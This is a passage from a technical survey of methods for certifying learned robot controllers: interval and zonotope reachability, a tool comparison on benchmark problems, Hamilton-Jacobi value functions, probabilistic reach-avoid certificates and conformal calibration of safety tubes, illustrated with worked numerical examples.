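- The next x is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

The true range is [0.4, 0.7] m. The loop shrinks a range 0.4 m wide to 0.3 m, but the calculation enlarges it to 0.7 m.

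Part of the excess arises inside the network, where interval arithmetic allows a command of −0.6 even though no single position produces it. That command requires both h₁ = 1.2, which happens only at x = 1.2, and h₂ = 0, which happens only at x ≤ 1. The rest arises when the calculation combines the command with the cart's dynamics. Even the exact command range, [−0.5, −0.4], gives [0.3, 0.8] for the next position, because the calculation pairs a cart at 0.8 with a command that only carts at 1 or beyond receive. Interval arithmetic doesn't record that the feedback command depends on the state.

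The excess compounds with each step, and after three steps the computed range is 1.45 m wide, while the true range is 0.075 m wide. A ball would have given a tighter bound because the loop never enlarges distances in this region. The nominal cart moves from 1 m to 0.5 m in one step, so a ball of radius 0.2 m around it gives [0.3, 0.7] after that step. Propagating sets improves on a tube only if the method keeps track of the dependence.

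### Keeping the dependence

*Linear bounds* keep x as a symbol while bounding each neuron's output. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the second neuron's output is at least 0 and at most 0.5x − 0.4, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. So u lies between −0.5x and −0.25x − 0.2, and the next position lies between 0.5x and 0.75x − 0.2. Substituting x = 0.8 in the lower bound and x = 1.2 in the upper bound then gives [0.4, 0.7], the exact range. The exactness is partly luck, because at x = 1 the upper bound is 0.55 while the true value is 0.5, and gaps of this kind add up over many neurons and steps. The lower line can also vary, since a(x − 1) never exceeds the neuron's output for any a between 0 and 1. Choosing x − 1 would have given a lower end of 0.3 instead of 0.4, so software tunes these slopes.

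A *zonotope* is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors to a center, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The cart starts at 1 + 0.2a. After one step its position is 0.525 + 0.15a + 0.025b, where the 0.025b term covers the error from replacing the bent neuron with a straight line. Later steps use the same a, so the calculation still distinguishes carts that started high from carts that started low.

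With several state variables, zonotopes also have the advantage that they can rotate, unlike boxes with sides along the axes. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it is √2 times as wide. After eight turns, this growth, called the wrapping effect, makes the box 16 times too wide, although the real set never grew.

*Taylor models* allow nonlinear dependence on the starting state by writing each quantity as a polynomial in that state plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, for a heading θ within 0.2 radians of straight ahead, 1 − θ²/2 approximates cos θ with an error below 0.0001. The number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of variables.

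The bluntest remedy is *splitting* the set and treating each piece separately. For the cart, the results compare as follows:

| Method | Next position | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.2, 0.9] | 0.70 m |
| Intervals, start split at x = 1 | [0.3, 0.8] | 0.50 m |
| Ball around the nominal cart | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.40 m |
| Zonotope | [0.35, 0.7] | 0.35 m |
| Linear bounds | [0.4, 0.7] | 0.30 m |
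| Exact | [0.4, 0.7] | 0.30 m |

With twenty equal pieces, plain intervals would come within 0.01 m of the true bound at each end. But twenty pieces per variable means 160,000 pieces for four state variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. It is better to split where doing so reduces the error most. The cart's network is exactly linear on either side of x = 1, so splitting once at that point and using linear bounds leaves no error.

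Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into boxes and give one fixed command in each. These controllers suit splitting particularly well because the command doesn't depend on the state within a box. The method can also extend a finite calculation to runs of any length, because once the set at one step lies inside the set at the step before, later steps can't add new states.

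### CLIPPER and the competition problems

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combined linear bounds with splitting in a tool called CLIPPER. CLIPPER treats the entire run as a single calculation that alternates between the network and the physics. It bounds neurons linearly, as above. For a physical term such as speed times the cosine of the heading, it first bounds the term on a grid, then fits one linear function above those bounds and one below.

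By default, CLIPPER computes a box at each step, which is fast but discards the dependencies among variables. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER keeps the starting state and the disturbances as symbols from the first step onward. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits either the range of a state variable at any step or the input range of a neuron, using gradients to estimate which split will tighten the result most. It processes many of the resulting pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

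The test problems are 12 reach-avoid problems on nine systems, taken from the 2025 edition of ARCH, a yearly competition for verification software. Akinwande and colleagues found that four of the requirements are false, which they checked by simulating runs from sampled starting states. For these four, they measured how long each tool took to compute the reachable sets. CORA, the strongest of the other tools, represents the sets as zonotopes in these tests.

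| Problem | State variables | Steps | Requirement | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | true | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | true | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | true | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | true | 3.5 s | no result |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | true | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | true | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
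| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | true | no result | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | true | no result | no result |
| TORA 2 | 4 | 10 | false | 0.3 s | 17.3 s |
| TORA 3 | 4 | 10 | false | 0.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | false | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | false | 14.6 s | no result |

CLIPPER certified six of the eight true requirements and CORA five. immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify certified three each, and CROWN-Reach one. If the sets computed for false requirements also count, CLIPPER solved 10 problems, CORA eight, immrax seven and the other three tools four each. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify encode the problem for a general-purpose optimizer and need ReLU networks, which rules out most of the problems on the list. On the unicycle, OvertPoly took about 66 minutes and OVERTVerify about four and a half hours.

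CORA's sets were usually tighter than CLIPPER's. CLIPPER reports boxes, so wrapping loosens its sets when a vehicle turns, which is probably why it was slower on the unicycle and navigation problems. Most of the looseness came from the physics rather than the network. In the unicycle's network of 500 neurons, only seven could be either on or off during the first pass, and CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems.

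The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the size of the starting region and the controller's training also matter. None of the tools solved the docking problem, which has only four variables and linear physics but a starting region of 36 m by 36 m, compared with 5 cm by 5 cm for the unicycle. The two navigation problems have the same robot and task, but the second controller was trained to be robust, and CORA verified it 36 times as fast as the first.

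These results are less informative about robustness to disturbances than they look. Only the unicycle's published description includes a disturbance, and it can change the unicycle's speed by at most 0.001 m/s over the whole run. The other certificates cover only a range of starting states. The study also converted continuous motion into discrete steps by moving the state in a straight line during each step, and a requirement that holds for one version of a system may fail for the other. The one-second step published for TORA 1 can't be the one the tools used. Five tools certified that the cart stays within its permitted range for 20 steps, but with a one-second step it leaves that range within three steps whatever the controller does.

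Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a car that brakes using camera images. An earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided, and CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe. A second network generates the images in place of a camera, so the proof covers only images that network can produce.

ARCH ran again in 2026, with four tools instead of the previous year's five.

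### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from the goal, whereas the methods so far compute forward from the initial states. It treats the run as a game between the controller and the disturbance. For each state x and number of remaining steps k, it defines a value V(x, k), the largest reach-avoid margin that some controller can guarantee against the worst allowed disturbance.

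If V is positive, success can be forced. If V is negative, some disturbance defeats every controller. (Papers differ on the sign. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use positive for safe, while others count negative values as success.)

With no steps left, V₀ is the smaller of the depth in the goal and the clearance from the forbidden region. With k steps left, the robot can count its present position as the arrival or go on:

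V_k(x) = min( clearance, max( depth, max over u of min over w of V_{k−1}(next state) ) ),

where u is the command and w the push. The outer minimum is there because the robot needs its clearance now in either case.

Suppose a robot can move 0.10 m per step toward a disc, a headwind can push it back by up to 0.03 m per step, and there are no obstacles. The robot then gains at least 0.07 m per step. Its value at 0.50 m outside the edge is −0.50 + 7 × 0.07 = −0.01 with seven steps left and +0.06 with eight, so it needs eight steps to guarantee reaching the disc against any wind within the bound. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation.

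This adds no conservatism from wrapping or lost dependencies, but solving it numerically requires a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, a system with twelve variables needs 10²⁴ points.

A positive value also means only that *some* controller would succeed, not necessarily the trained one. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the controller and let only the disturbance and the sensing error vary. For a neural network, they bound the commands it can give over all state estimates within the sensing error, then let the adversary pick any command within those bounds. This can't miss a failure, but it may include combinations of commands that the network would never give, so the result can be too pessimistic.

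### When a network approximates the value

To avoid the grid, or to get an answer quickly when obstacles move, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. The sign of the approximation is unreliable near zero. If the approximation is off by 0.05, a state with a computed value of +0.03 may have a true value of −0.02, and nobody knows the size of the error in advance. The controller's commands can also be wrong, because they depend on the slope of the approximation, which can be inaccurate even where its value is accurate.

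In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) handle both problems by testing the controller that the learned function produces. Their network takes a map of obstacles and returns the value function for a wheeled robot that must retreat to a safe area within 8 seconds. They keep only the states whose value clears a threshold stricter than zero, draw random starts from that region, and simulate the retreat from each one without disturbances. Each simulated run must then pass the margin test. The tube radius grows to about half a meter by the end of the run because the robot replays its planned commands without feedback.

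The region passes if its samples contain so few failures that the result would be very unlikely at the failure rate being ruled out. If none of 270 samples fail, a failure rate above 5% can be excluded with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The method tests many thresholds to find the largest region that passes. Each extra test is another chance to pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds.

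To test a region certified at a failure rate of 0.5%, they then ran the robot on 4,000 new maps with random disturbances. It failed twice, both times by arriving too late, and never hit anything. In a separate comparison, they chose the threshold for each map at a permitted failure rate of 5%. The certified region covered about 78% of the true region and included no grid points outside it. Prediction and certification together took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for the exact solver. On a finer grid, they took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the solver.

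The certificate covers worst-case pushes but only an average over starts, so the permitted failures could all come from one corner of the region.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray describe other recent approaches that avoid sampling. In two papers from 2025 and 2026, automated solvers prove a bound on how much the learned function can violate the differential equation at any state. This bound limits the error in V, which gives regions certain to lie inside or outside the true region. The guarantee covers the region but not the controller derived from the learned function. Another 2025 method looks for counterexamples and trains on them, but for nonlinear systems its certificate holds only for a piecewise-linear approximation.

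### Random disturbances

Against an adversary, a robot that slips backward now and then may have no certificate at all, since the adversary can make it slip every time. If the slips are random, we can bound the probability of success instead. The tool is a function C of the state that resembles a gambler's fortune:

- C is never negative.
- C is at most 1 at the start.
- C is at least A in the forbidden region.
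- Until the robot reaches the goal or C reaches A, the expected value of C falls at each step by at least some fixed amount.

The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/A. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, because otherwise the average fortune would exceed $1. By the same argument, the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever entering a region where C is at least 20. It can't wander forever either, because C would then have to fall below zero on average.

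Suppose a robot stands on tile 2 of a row, with a hole at tile 0 and its charger at tile 5. In each step it moves one tile toward the charger with probability 0.8 and one tile back with probability 0.2. Let C = 16/4ᵏ on tile k, so C is 1 at the start and 16 at the hole. A step forward divides C by 4 and a step back multiplies it by 4, so its expected value after one step is 0.8 × C/4 + 0.2 × 4C = C. The expected value doesn't need to fall here, because the robot is certain to reach the hole or the charger eventually. The chance of falling into the hole is therefore at most 1/16, or 6.25%, and the exact figure is 6.16%.

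For realistic systems, the hard part is finding C. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) searches among polynomials with the sum-of-squares method. It reverses C, using a function that is high in the goal and low in the forbidden region, and allows a different polynomial at each step. For an aircraft model with three state variables, about 99% of simulated runs succeed. A single polynomial of degree 10 certifies a success probability of 0%, and one of degree 24 certifies 90% after seven minutes of computing. A sequence of polynomials of degree 6 certifies 98% in just over a minute.

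The approach soon becomes slow on more complex models. For a model of room temperatures that also has three variables but includes nonlinear terms, certifying a 79% success rate took 100 minutes. The success rate in simulation was 82%.

### Contact

Impacts break the distance-based tube, but they are not in themselves a problem for a function like C, because it doesn't compare runs. Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, require C to fall on average at a fixed rate between contacts. At each contact, the expected value of C just after the impact must not exceed its value just before.

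In the main example, a robot dribbles a ball 16 m past three obstacles. It kicks the ball whenever the ball comes to rest, and the direction and speed of each kick are slightly random. A filter allows a proposed kick if the ball's path and stopping point stay far enough from the obstacles and C is expected to fall enough. Otherwise it picks the best safe kick from 100 alternatives. The filter works with any policy that proposes kicks, including a learned one. For this course, C is at most 0.967 at the start and A is 20, so the certified probability of success is 1 − 0.967/20, or 95.1%.

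Without the filter, the policy hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 episodes. With the filter, it reached the target in all 200 without a collision, and the filter replaced 60% of the proposed kicks. The comparison favors the filter because the unfiltered policy aims straight at the target and ignores the obstacles, one of which is only 0.15 m from that line. A planner that accounted for the obstacles would be a stronger baseline. The certificate looks conservative. It allows a failure rate of 4.9%, whereas 200 successes in 200 episodes give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.5%. Its bound on the expected number of kicks is 194, and the robot needed 5.9 on average.

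Xia and Cosner verified the condition between kicks over whole boxes of states, but they checked the condition at kicks on a grid, with an allowance for the gaps between grid points. Such gaps mattered in another of their examples, a hopping robot that has to shed excess energy over a dozen or so landings, with a damper that fails in 0.3% of them. Their first candidate for C satisfied every condition on the grid, but a check over whole boxes found a spot on the edge of the forbidden region where C was 0.005 below the required level of 10. They added points there and searched again, and the second candidate passed. It certifies a 90% chance of success. In 6,000 simulated runs the robot never failed, though two runs hit the time limit before it had finished.

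## Calibrating a tube from recorded runs

The tubes and reachable sets so far come from a model of the closed loop and bounds on whatever the model leaves out. If the robot is available for testing, we can measure the tube's radius instead. We run the robot N times under the conditions it will meet in use, record the largest distance from the nominal position in each run, sort these N distances, and take one of the largest as the radius. This method, called *conformal prediction*, doesn't require λ, w or access to the network's weights, but it gives only a probabilistic certificate.

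### Which deviation to take

Suppose we have 100 runs and accept a risk level of δ = 0.05. The 95th smallest deviation is slightly too small to use as the radius.

To see why, consider the next run together with the N recorded ones. Assume that these N + 1 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The next run is then equally likely to have the smallest deviation of all, the second smallest, and so on. Its deviation is at most the kth smallest recorded one if it takes one of the first k places, which has probability k/(N + 1). (Ties can only raise this.) For a probability of at least 1 − δ, the smallest suitable rank is

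k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so k = 96. The 96th smallest deviation covers the next run with probability 96/101, or 95.05%, and the 95th only with probability 94.06%.

If the 96th smallest deviation is 0.09 m, the doorway robot's next run stays within 0.09 m of the nominal one with probability at least 95%. Because 0.09 m is less than the 0.12 m margin, the run also succeeds with at least that probability.

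Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) that N must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, because the rank can't exceed N. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs, a 99% guarantee 99, and a 99.9% guarantee 999. At a minute per run, 999 runs take about 17 hours.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. If the tires wear down during testing, later runs deviate more, so the next run is likely to deviate more than the recorded ones. If someone averages the recorded runs to get the nominal trajectory, those runs lie closer to it than a new one will. Runs from the policy's training data aren't exchangeable with new runs either, because the policy was fit to them. A run that ends early in a crash has to count as an infinite deviation, because dropping it would overstate the tube's coverage.

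### One score per run

We could instead calibrate a separate radius for each time step, so that each radius holds with probability 95%. The doorway robot's run has 85 steps. If the outcomes at each step were independent, only about 1.3% of runs would stay inside the tube throughout.

The standard fix is to divide δ among the steps. Each step then gets a risk of 0.05/85, or 1 in 1,700, and the rank formula requires at least 1,699 runs instead of 19. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) divided δ this way in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* when they predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 200 steps. They had 5,680 flights for calibration, and at δ = 0.05 the formula selects the largest recorded error at each step. In their driving tests they had 200 calibration runs, enough for separate bounds on at most ten steps, so they didn't use separate bounds there.

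Taking each run's largest deviation first avoids the division, because a run whose largest deviation is below the radius is inside the tube at every step. But the radius is then the same throughout the run. To let it vary, we can score each run by its largest ratio of deviation to expected width σ_t over all steps t. If q is the calibrated ratio, the tube has radius q·σ_t at step t. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planning method tested on a vehicle with a trailer, normalizes errors this way for each coordinate and step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) chooses the weights by optimization. The widths must come from different runs than those used for the ranking. For a single task, the margin at step t is a sensible choice of σ_t, since any q below 1 then certifies the task.

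### Unlucky calibration sets

The 95% is an average over the random draw of both the 100 recorded runs and the next run. But an engineer usually calibrates once and uses the same tube for thousands of runs. If the recorded runs happen to produce a tube with less than 95% coverage, using it for more runs won't raise that coverage.

How bad can it be? Assume that the runs are independent, and let z be the deviation that a fraction ε of all future runs exceeds. If the radius is the sth largest recorded deviation, it is smaller than z exactly when fewer than s recorded runs exceed z. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that more than a fraction ε of future runs leave the tube is

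Σ C(N, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed over j from 0 to s − 1,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N.

The 96th smallest of 100 deviations is the fifth largest, so s = 5. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives a 44% chance that a tube chosen by the rank rule will cover less than 95% of future runs. In one calibration in twenty, more than 8.9% of future runs will leave the tube. Using the 99th smallest deviation instead reduces the chance of covering less than 95% from 44% to 3.7%. At least 59 runs are needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, with the largest recorded deviation as the radius.

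The same formula is central to *scenario optimization*, which builds a design from random samples and bounds the probability that a new sample violates it. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use it to certify their learned regions. Papers on conformal control often use a simpler correction that replaces δ in the rank with δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where β is the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. This correction is convenient in proofs but needs more runs. With δ = β = 0.05, it requires at least 600, while the exact formula requires 59.

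### The collective tube

*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) presents a controller built around a tube calibrated with one score per run. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, executes the first command, and plans again. Each plan must leave room for the tube.

The usual approach calibrates a bound for each step and each limit, then adds up their risks. Calafiore calibrates the error over the whole planning horizon at once. If a recorded error trajectory is extreme at ten steps, it counts as one violation instead of ten.

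The test system has a position and a velocity, and the controller plans 15 steps ahead. The disturbances include occasional large pushes, and a parameter ρ sets how similar the pushes within one trajectory are. Calafiore used 2,500 simulated error trajectories to set the widths σ_t, another 2,500 to calibrate, and 80,000 to test. The tube excludes 100 of the calibration trajectories, so s = 101, and the binomial formula guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 4.71% of new trajectories will leave the tube. The separate bounds had a target of 5%.

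| ρ | Left the collective tube | Left the tube from separate bounds | Reduction in total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67% | 2.54% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | 3.92% | 1.14% | 27.1% |
| 0.95 | 4.09% | 0.60% | 45.4% |

When pushes are similar, the same few trajectories violate many bounds, so adding up the risks counts those trajectories repeatedly. Separate bounds are a weak baseline, but Calafiore also tried an earlier conformal method that scores whole trajectories using ellipsoids. At ρ = 0.85, that method reduced the total width by 20.6%, compared with 35.5% for the collective tube.

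Most of this advantage disappeared when the controllers ran. At ρ = 0.85, they ran 40 times with each tube and never violated a limit. The average cost was 56.89 with the collective tube, 57.29 with separate bounds and 56.83 with ellipsoids. The planner found a valid plan from 407 of 475 starting states with the collective tube and from 395 with separate bounds. One reason is that Calafiore had to widen the collective tube, in one place by 0.30, so that the old plan, shifted by a step, would remain valid when the controller planned again.

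The certificate also covers only one plan at a time. The risk bounds add up across plans, so the bound for the 35 plans in each test run is 35 × 4.71%, or 165%, and a bound above 100% gives no guarantee for the whole run. If the tube included all 2,500 calibration trajectories, s would be 1 and the bound would fall to about 0.12% per plan and 4.2% per run, but the tube would be wider. For operation without a time limit, Calafiore suggests adding a backup controller with a worst-case guarantee.

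Two conditions limit the method's use with learned controllers. If the engineer also optimizes the tube's shape on the calibration runs, s must include every run that could influence the shape, so it can be far larger than the number of runs left out plus one. The theory also covers only linear systems with a fixed feedback law, where the error evolves the same way whatever the plan, so engineers can replay recorded disturbances for any plan. In a nonlinear loop, the error can depend on the plan, and Calafiore leaves that case open.

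### Scoring something other than the deviation

The rank rule works for any score that assigns one number to a run, so it can also calibrate the disturbance bound, with the largest push in each run as the score. If that push is at most 8 mm with probability 95%, the recursion with λ = 0.9 gives a tube radius of 0.08 m with the same probability. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies this method to a *latent world model*, a network that predicts the effect of commands in a compressed representation of what the robot observes. It calibrates the model's one-step prediction errors and designs a feedback controller whose tube holds for every error within the calibrated bound. Such a tube can be computed for a new plan without new runs if the errors along that plan are no larger. But the calculation allows for all the pushes to act in the same direction, while a measured deviation reflects only how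 they actually combined. The tube in *Pixels to Proofs* also surrounds the compressed state, so a claim about a doorway requires a further bound on the robot's position.

The other option is to calibrate the task's robustness value. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs the doorway robot stays within 0.08 m of its nominal position, and in the other ten it rolls 0.13 m too far into the disc. The 96th smallest deviation is 0.13 m, which exceeds the nominal robustness value of 0.12 m, so the tube fails the test. The ten long runs, however, ended deeper in the goal than the nominal run. If each run is scored by how far its robustness value falls below the nominal value, no score exceeds 0.08 m, and the task passes with a margin of 0.04 m.

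Lindemann, Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on the F-16, which had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They measured errors from a neural network's forecast of the flight instead of from a nominal run. In 96 of 100 test flights, the true robustness value was within the calibrated distance of the forecast value, against a target of 95%. Every flight that either method declared safe was safe. The method that goes through the states gave lower estimates of the robustness value, but it shows which condition is at risk and when. For a simulated car whose steering policy came from imitation learning, the direct method was within its bound in 95 of 100 runs, and it wrongly declared one run safe.

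A calibrated robustness value applies to one task. If the disc moves and the robot's motion doesn't change, we can score the recorded runs again, but each certificate has its own 5% risk. The failures may occur in different runs, so the risk that at least one task fails can exceed 5%. A tube covers all these tasks at once. The robot stays inside the tube in 95% of runs, and in those runs, every task with a margin above the tube's radius succeeds.

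*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores each run by its total violation of a precomputed safety condition, a measure further removed from distance. A passing run scores zero. If the score at the selected rank is zero, the certificate amounts to a count of passing runs and does not show how narrowly they passed.

### When the tube changes the controller

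When a planner uses the tube's radius, for example by keeping that distance from obstacles, the robot behaves differently than it did during calibration. The recorded runs are then no longer exchangeable with the next one.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which this turns a safe robot into one that always fails. The robot starts at a position x between 0 and 1 on a line and must not go below 0. According to the engineer's model, command u moves it at speed u, but it actually moves in the opposite direction, at −(1 + x)u. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so the robot moves away from 0 and every run is safe. In these runs, the model's speed is wrong by at most 1.34 in 90% of cases. A safety filter then uses this bound to try to keep the robot away from 0. It commands a speed of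 at least 0.84 in the direction that the model predicts is away from 0, and the robot crosses 0 within 1.2 seconds from every start. The model error exceeds the calibrated bound in all these runs.

The example is extreme, but it exposes a real gap in a published procedure. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) calibrates a bound of this kind once and builds the controller from it.

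The simplest remedy is to stop changing the controller and record new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) first calibrates a rule for switching to a backup policy, then certifies the combined policy on runs of that policy. This requires a second batch of runs, and another after every later change to the controller.

*Robust conformal prediction* instead enlarges the radius to allow for the change. Suppose that changing the planner's radius from r to r′ can increase any run's deviation by at most κ·|r′ − r|. If q is the calibrated deviation under the old radius, the new one is valid when

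r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

If the old radius is 0.20 m, q = 0.10 m and κ = 0.3, switching to a radius of 0.10 m isn't safe, because changing the radius by 0.10 m could increase the deviation to 0.13 m. The smallest valid radius is (0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20)/1.3 = 0.123 m. If new runs under that radius again give q = 0.10 m, the next radius is 0.105 m. The extra radius is therefore mostly temporary and shrinks as the controller settles.

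In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a target coverage of 90%. The robust radius settled at about 0.78. With methods that calibrated only once, the radius was about 0.54 and the car reached its goal at lower cost, but almost none of the pedestrian's paths stayed inside the tubes. Recalibrating each round without the extra term also gave near-zero coverage at first, but coverage later recovered. Most of the difference between 0.54 and 0.78 comes from the pedestrian's real response to the car, which a single calibration misses.

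The 2026 paper repeated the comparison in a maze with 17 round obstacles, this time calibrating the model error. Coverage was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with plain recalibration and 99.8% with the robust method. The robust method's coverage was well above the 90% target, partly because the simplified correction for unlucky calibration sets selects the 198th smallest of 200 scores. No robot hit an obstacle with any of the three methods.

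The bound that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive for κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, but their proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, which could introduce further error. In a test with simulated quadcopters, they used κ = 0.6, outside the range of the proof, and the radius still fell from 8 m to about 1 m.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the robust method to teams of robots. According to the paper, two other approaches give weaker guarantees. One is iterative and guarantees that the process converges, but not that each updated policy is covered. The other controls only the long-run average of misses.

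Choosing among plans causes a related problem even if the controller is fixed. *JEPA-Shield* notes that its guarantee holds for a typical plan, not for all the candidates the planner examines. If a planner compares 100 candidates and picks the one that looks best, it may favor plans with overly optimistic predictions. The chosen plan can then fail far more than 5% of the time.

### When conditions change after calibration

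If the controller stays the same but conditions change sharply in a small fraction of runs, the loss of coverage is limited. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that coverage drops by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Suppose the floor was always dry during calibration but is wet in 3% of the doorway robot's future runs. The guaranteed coverage then falls from 95% to 92%, however badly the robot slides. We can restore the 95% guarantee by calibrating at δ = 0.02, which selects the 99th smallest of 100 deviations instead of the 96th.

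*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) corrects the robustness value for distribution shift. In the tests of *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), only the corrected method reached the 80% coverage target after a shift. Such corrections require a limit on the size of the shift to be set in advance, and the calibration runs can't provide one.

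If the calibration set includes some wet runs but too few, we can reweight it. With wet floors in 10% of the recorded runs and 30% of future ones, each wet run counts three times as much and each dry one 7/9 as much. This works when the only change is in a known proportion. For camera images or whole trajectories, the ratio of new to old probabilities is very hard to estimate, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to using such methods in practice. Reactive methods avoid the ratio by adjusting the bound after they observe misses, but this is little help if a miss destroys the robot.

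A small change that affects every run requires a different correction. Suppose a new draft pushes the doorway robot by an extra 1 mm per step. If the robot's earlier runs were very repeatable, the old and new deviations may hardly overlap, which makes the total variation bound useless. With λ = 0.9, the extra push moves any run by at most 10 mm, so adding 10 mm to the calibrated radius restores the guarantee. The radius grows from 0.09 m to 0.10 m, which still fits inside the margin. This correction requires knowing λ, which takes some of the modeling that calibration had made unnecessary.

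## Extending a certificate to held-out tasks

A *held-out task* is a task or combination of task parameters that is absent from the training data. Wind moves the robot but not the disc, whereas a new task can move both, so we have to measure the margin against the new task's success condition.

The doorway robot stops 0.12 m inside the near edge of its disc. Suppose the disc moves 0.08 m farther away, and giving the policy the disc's new position provably changes the robot's position by at most 0.10 m at any moment. The margin must now be measured against the new disc. The old run ends only 0.04 m inside it, which is less than 0.10 m, so the test fails even though the old margin of 0.12 m was large enough. If the disc moves 0.08 m closer instead, the old run ends 0.20 m inside it. The smallest clearance is then the 0.15 m at the door frame, which is more than 0.10 m, so the test passes.

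If the disc moves half a meter away, the old run stops 0.38 m short of it. No tube around a failing run can pass the test, even though a policy that drives to wherever the disc is would succeed. Centering the tube on the run that an ideal policy would make on the new task fixes this, and a planner can often compute that run and its margin. The radius then has to cover the difference between the learned policy and the ideal one. The main difficulty is bounding that difference on a task the learned policy has never seen.

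### Eight tracks and three gate sizes

Mitra and colleagues attempt such a bound for their simulated racing drone. Each task combines two *factors*, the track and the size of the gate openings. There are eight tracks with 2 to 10 gates each, and the openings have half-widths of 0.3 m, 0.762 m or 1.0 m. Four of the 24 combinations are too hard for the drone's flight controller. The policy trained on 14 of the other 20, leaving six for testing. Every track and every gate size appears in training, so only the combinations are new in testing.

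To complete a task, the drone's center has to pass within the half-width of each gate's center, in the right order. Changing the gate size leaves the gates in place, so a run through the centers of the standard gates also passes through the centers of the narrow ones, but its margin falls from 0.762 m to 0.3 m. If the run misses a center by 0.2 m, only 0.1 m is left at a narrow gate. The body of a real drone 25 cm across also takes up about 0.125 m of the half-width. A different track has gates in different places, so it needs its own nominal run.

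### Diffusion policies and scores

The drone's diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps to produce a whole flight plan of 32 points, each with a position and a speed, or 128 numbers in all. A conventional controller then flies the plan.

At each denoising step, the network estimates the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the plan's probability density. The score points in the direction that increases the plan's probability density fastest. For a single number a drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the score is (m − a)/v, which points toward the mean and grows with distance from it.

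Logarithms turn products into sums, so the effects of separate factors can be added. Suppose the network's score for the speed at one point of the plan is 0.2 given neither factor, 0.6 given only the track, and −0.5 given only the gate size. The track then adds 0.4, and the gate size subtracts 0.7. The *composed score* is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the planned speed should decrease slightly at that point. One network can compute all three scores because training replaces each factor with a blank 10% of the time.

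The sum is exact if the two factors are independent given the plan and the observation. This is roughly true if we can infer the track from the route and the gate size from the speed. It would be false if the expert slowed down both for narrow gates and for one track's sharp turns. A slow plan could then have either explanation, and learning the track would change our guess about the gates.

Let ε be the largest difference between the composed score and the correct one. In the theorem of Mitra and colleagues, ε is at most

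2√(GM) + 3η + L₁δ₁ + L₂δ₂.

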